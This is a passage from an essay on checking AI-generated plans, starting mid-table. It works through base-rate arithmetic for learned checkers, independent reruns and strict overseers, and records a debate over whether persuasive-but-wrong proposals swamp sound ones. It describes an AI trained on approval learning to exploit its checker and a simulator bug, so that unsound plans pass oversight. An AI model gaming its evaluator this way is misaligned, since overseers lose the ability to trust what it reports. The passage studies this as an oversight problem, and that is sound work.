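| 20% | 190 | 19% |
| 52% | about 491 | 8% |

Even though the checker rejects 95% of nonsense, half of the plans it accepts are nonsense, because nonsense is so much more common than sound plans. If training teaches the AI to exploit the checker, as happens when an AI over-optimises for a learned evaluator, b (the share of nonsense accepted) might rise from 5% to 20%. The checker would then approve more than twice as many plans, but fewer than one in five of them would be sound.

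The last row comes from a test of human reviewers. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent a credible but badly flawed paper to 304 open-access publishers, and 157 accepted it. Many of these journals were probably much less careful than a serious overseer would be, so the figure shows how bad checking can get but isn't a typical failure rate.

An independent rerun considerably raises the share of sound plans among those that pass. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that sound plans pass the rerun 80% of the time and unsound ones 5% of the time. Even if the checker has already let through 20% of the unsound plans, the rerun leaves 36 sound plans and about 10 unsound ones, so 79% are sound. But if the tricks that fooled the checker also get unsound plans through the rerun 60% of the time, 114 unsound plans remain and the share of sound plans falls to 24%.

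The overseer could also be much stricter. If it accepted only 10% of sound plans and 0.1% of unsound ones, it would approve five good plans and about one bad one. The AI can easily generate more plans, which makes up for some of the good ones lost. But a strict overseer would tend to reject the sound ideas that look most like pseudoscience, which in 1930 might have included continental drift.

### Whether bad proposals outnumber good ones

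The assumption that 50 plans in 1,000 are sound may be much too optimistic. In an online discussion about using AI to write proposals for making AI safe, one participant imagined every possible text of 10,000 bits, about 1,250 characters. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ of these would be proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then work about once in 10³⁰ tries. Selecting harder for a promising appearance wouldn't help, so the missing 100 bits of selection would have to come from something that depends on whether a proposal works.

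A critic replied that the same count applies to people. Nearly everything a person could write that looks like good research would be persuasive and wrong, but that doesn't much help us decide whether to trust a particular researcher. The count also stays the same however clever the evaluator is, so the critic thought it left out what matters. Fooling an evaluator who has only a few minutes is easier than doing good work. If the evaluator has a long time and help from informed critics, the critic thought good work quickly becomes easier, though this depends on the kind of work.

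Defenders of the argument accepted that time helps, but doubted that it helps enough. One guessed that a leading researcher might still find 2¹⁵⁰ proposals persuasive after five years of study, and that only about one in 10¹⁵ of those would be good. Another argued that people can examine how they reached their own conclusions, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI may think so differently from us that it could more easily invent a readable path to its conclusion than follow one.

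The critic is right that counting possible texts doesn't give the odds that a real AI will propose a bad plan, because it doesn't pick texts at random. A model that learned from good science might propose mostly good science. But training on approval rewards persuasive plans equally, whether they are good or bad, and if bad ones are far more numerous, the search will probably find them first. Several historical cases also support the critic's point about time. The Bogdanov papers got past hurried referees but didn't survive days of questioning by specialists. Mochizuki's proof is the exception, because years of expert study left its status in dispute.

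Reruns could in principle supply the missing selection. A pass in the independent rerun above multiplies the odds by 16, which is 4 bits. Twenty-five such tests would supply all 100 bits, but a sound plan would pass all of them less than 0.4% of the time. The tests would also have to be independent, meaning that an empty plan that passed one would be no more likely to pass the next. They would not be independent if the AI had found a bug in the simulator, because it would then pass them all.
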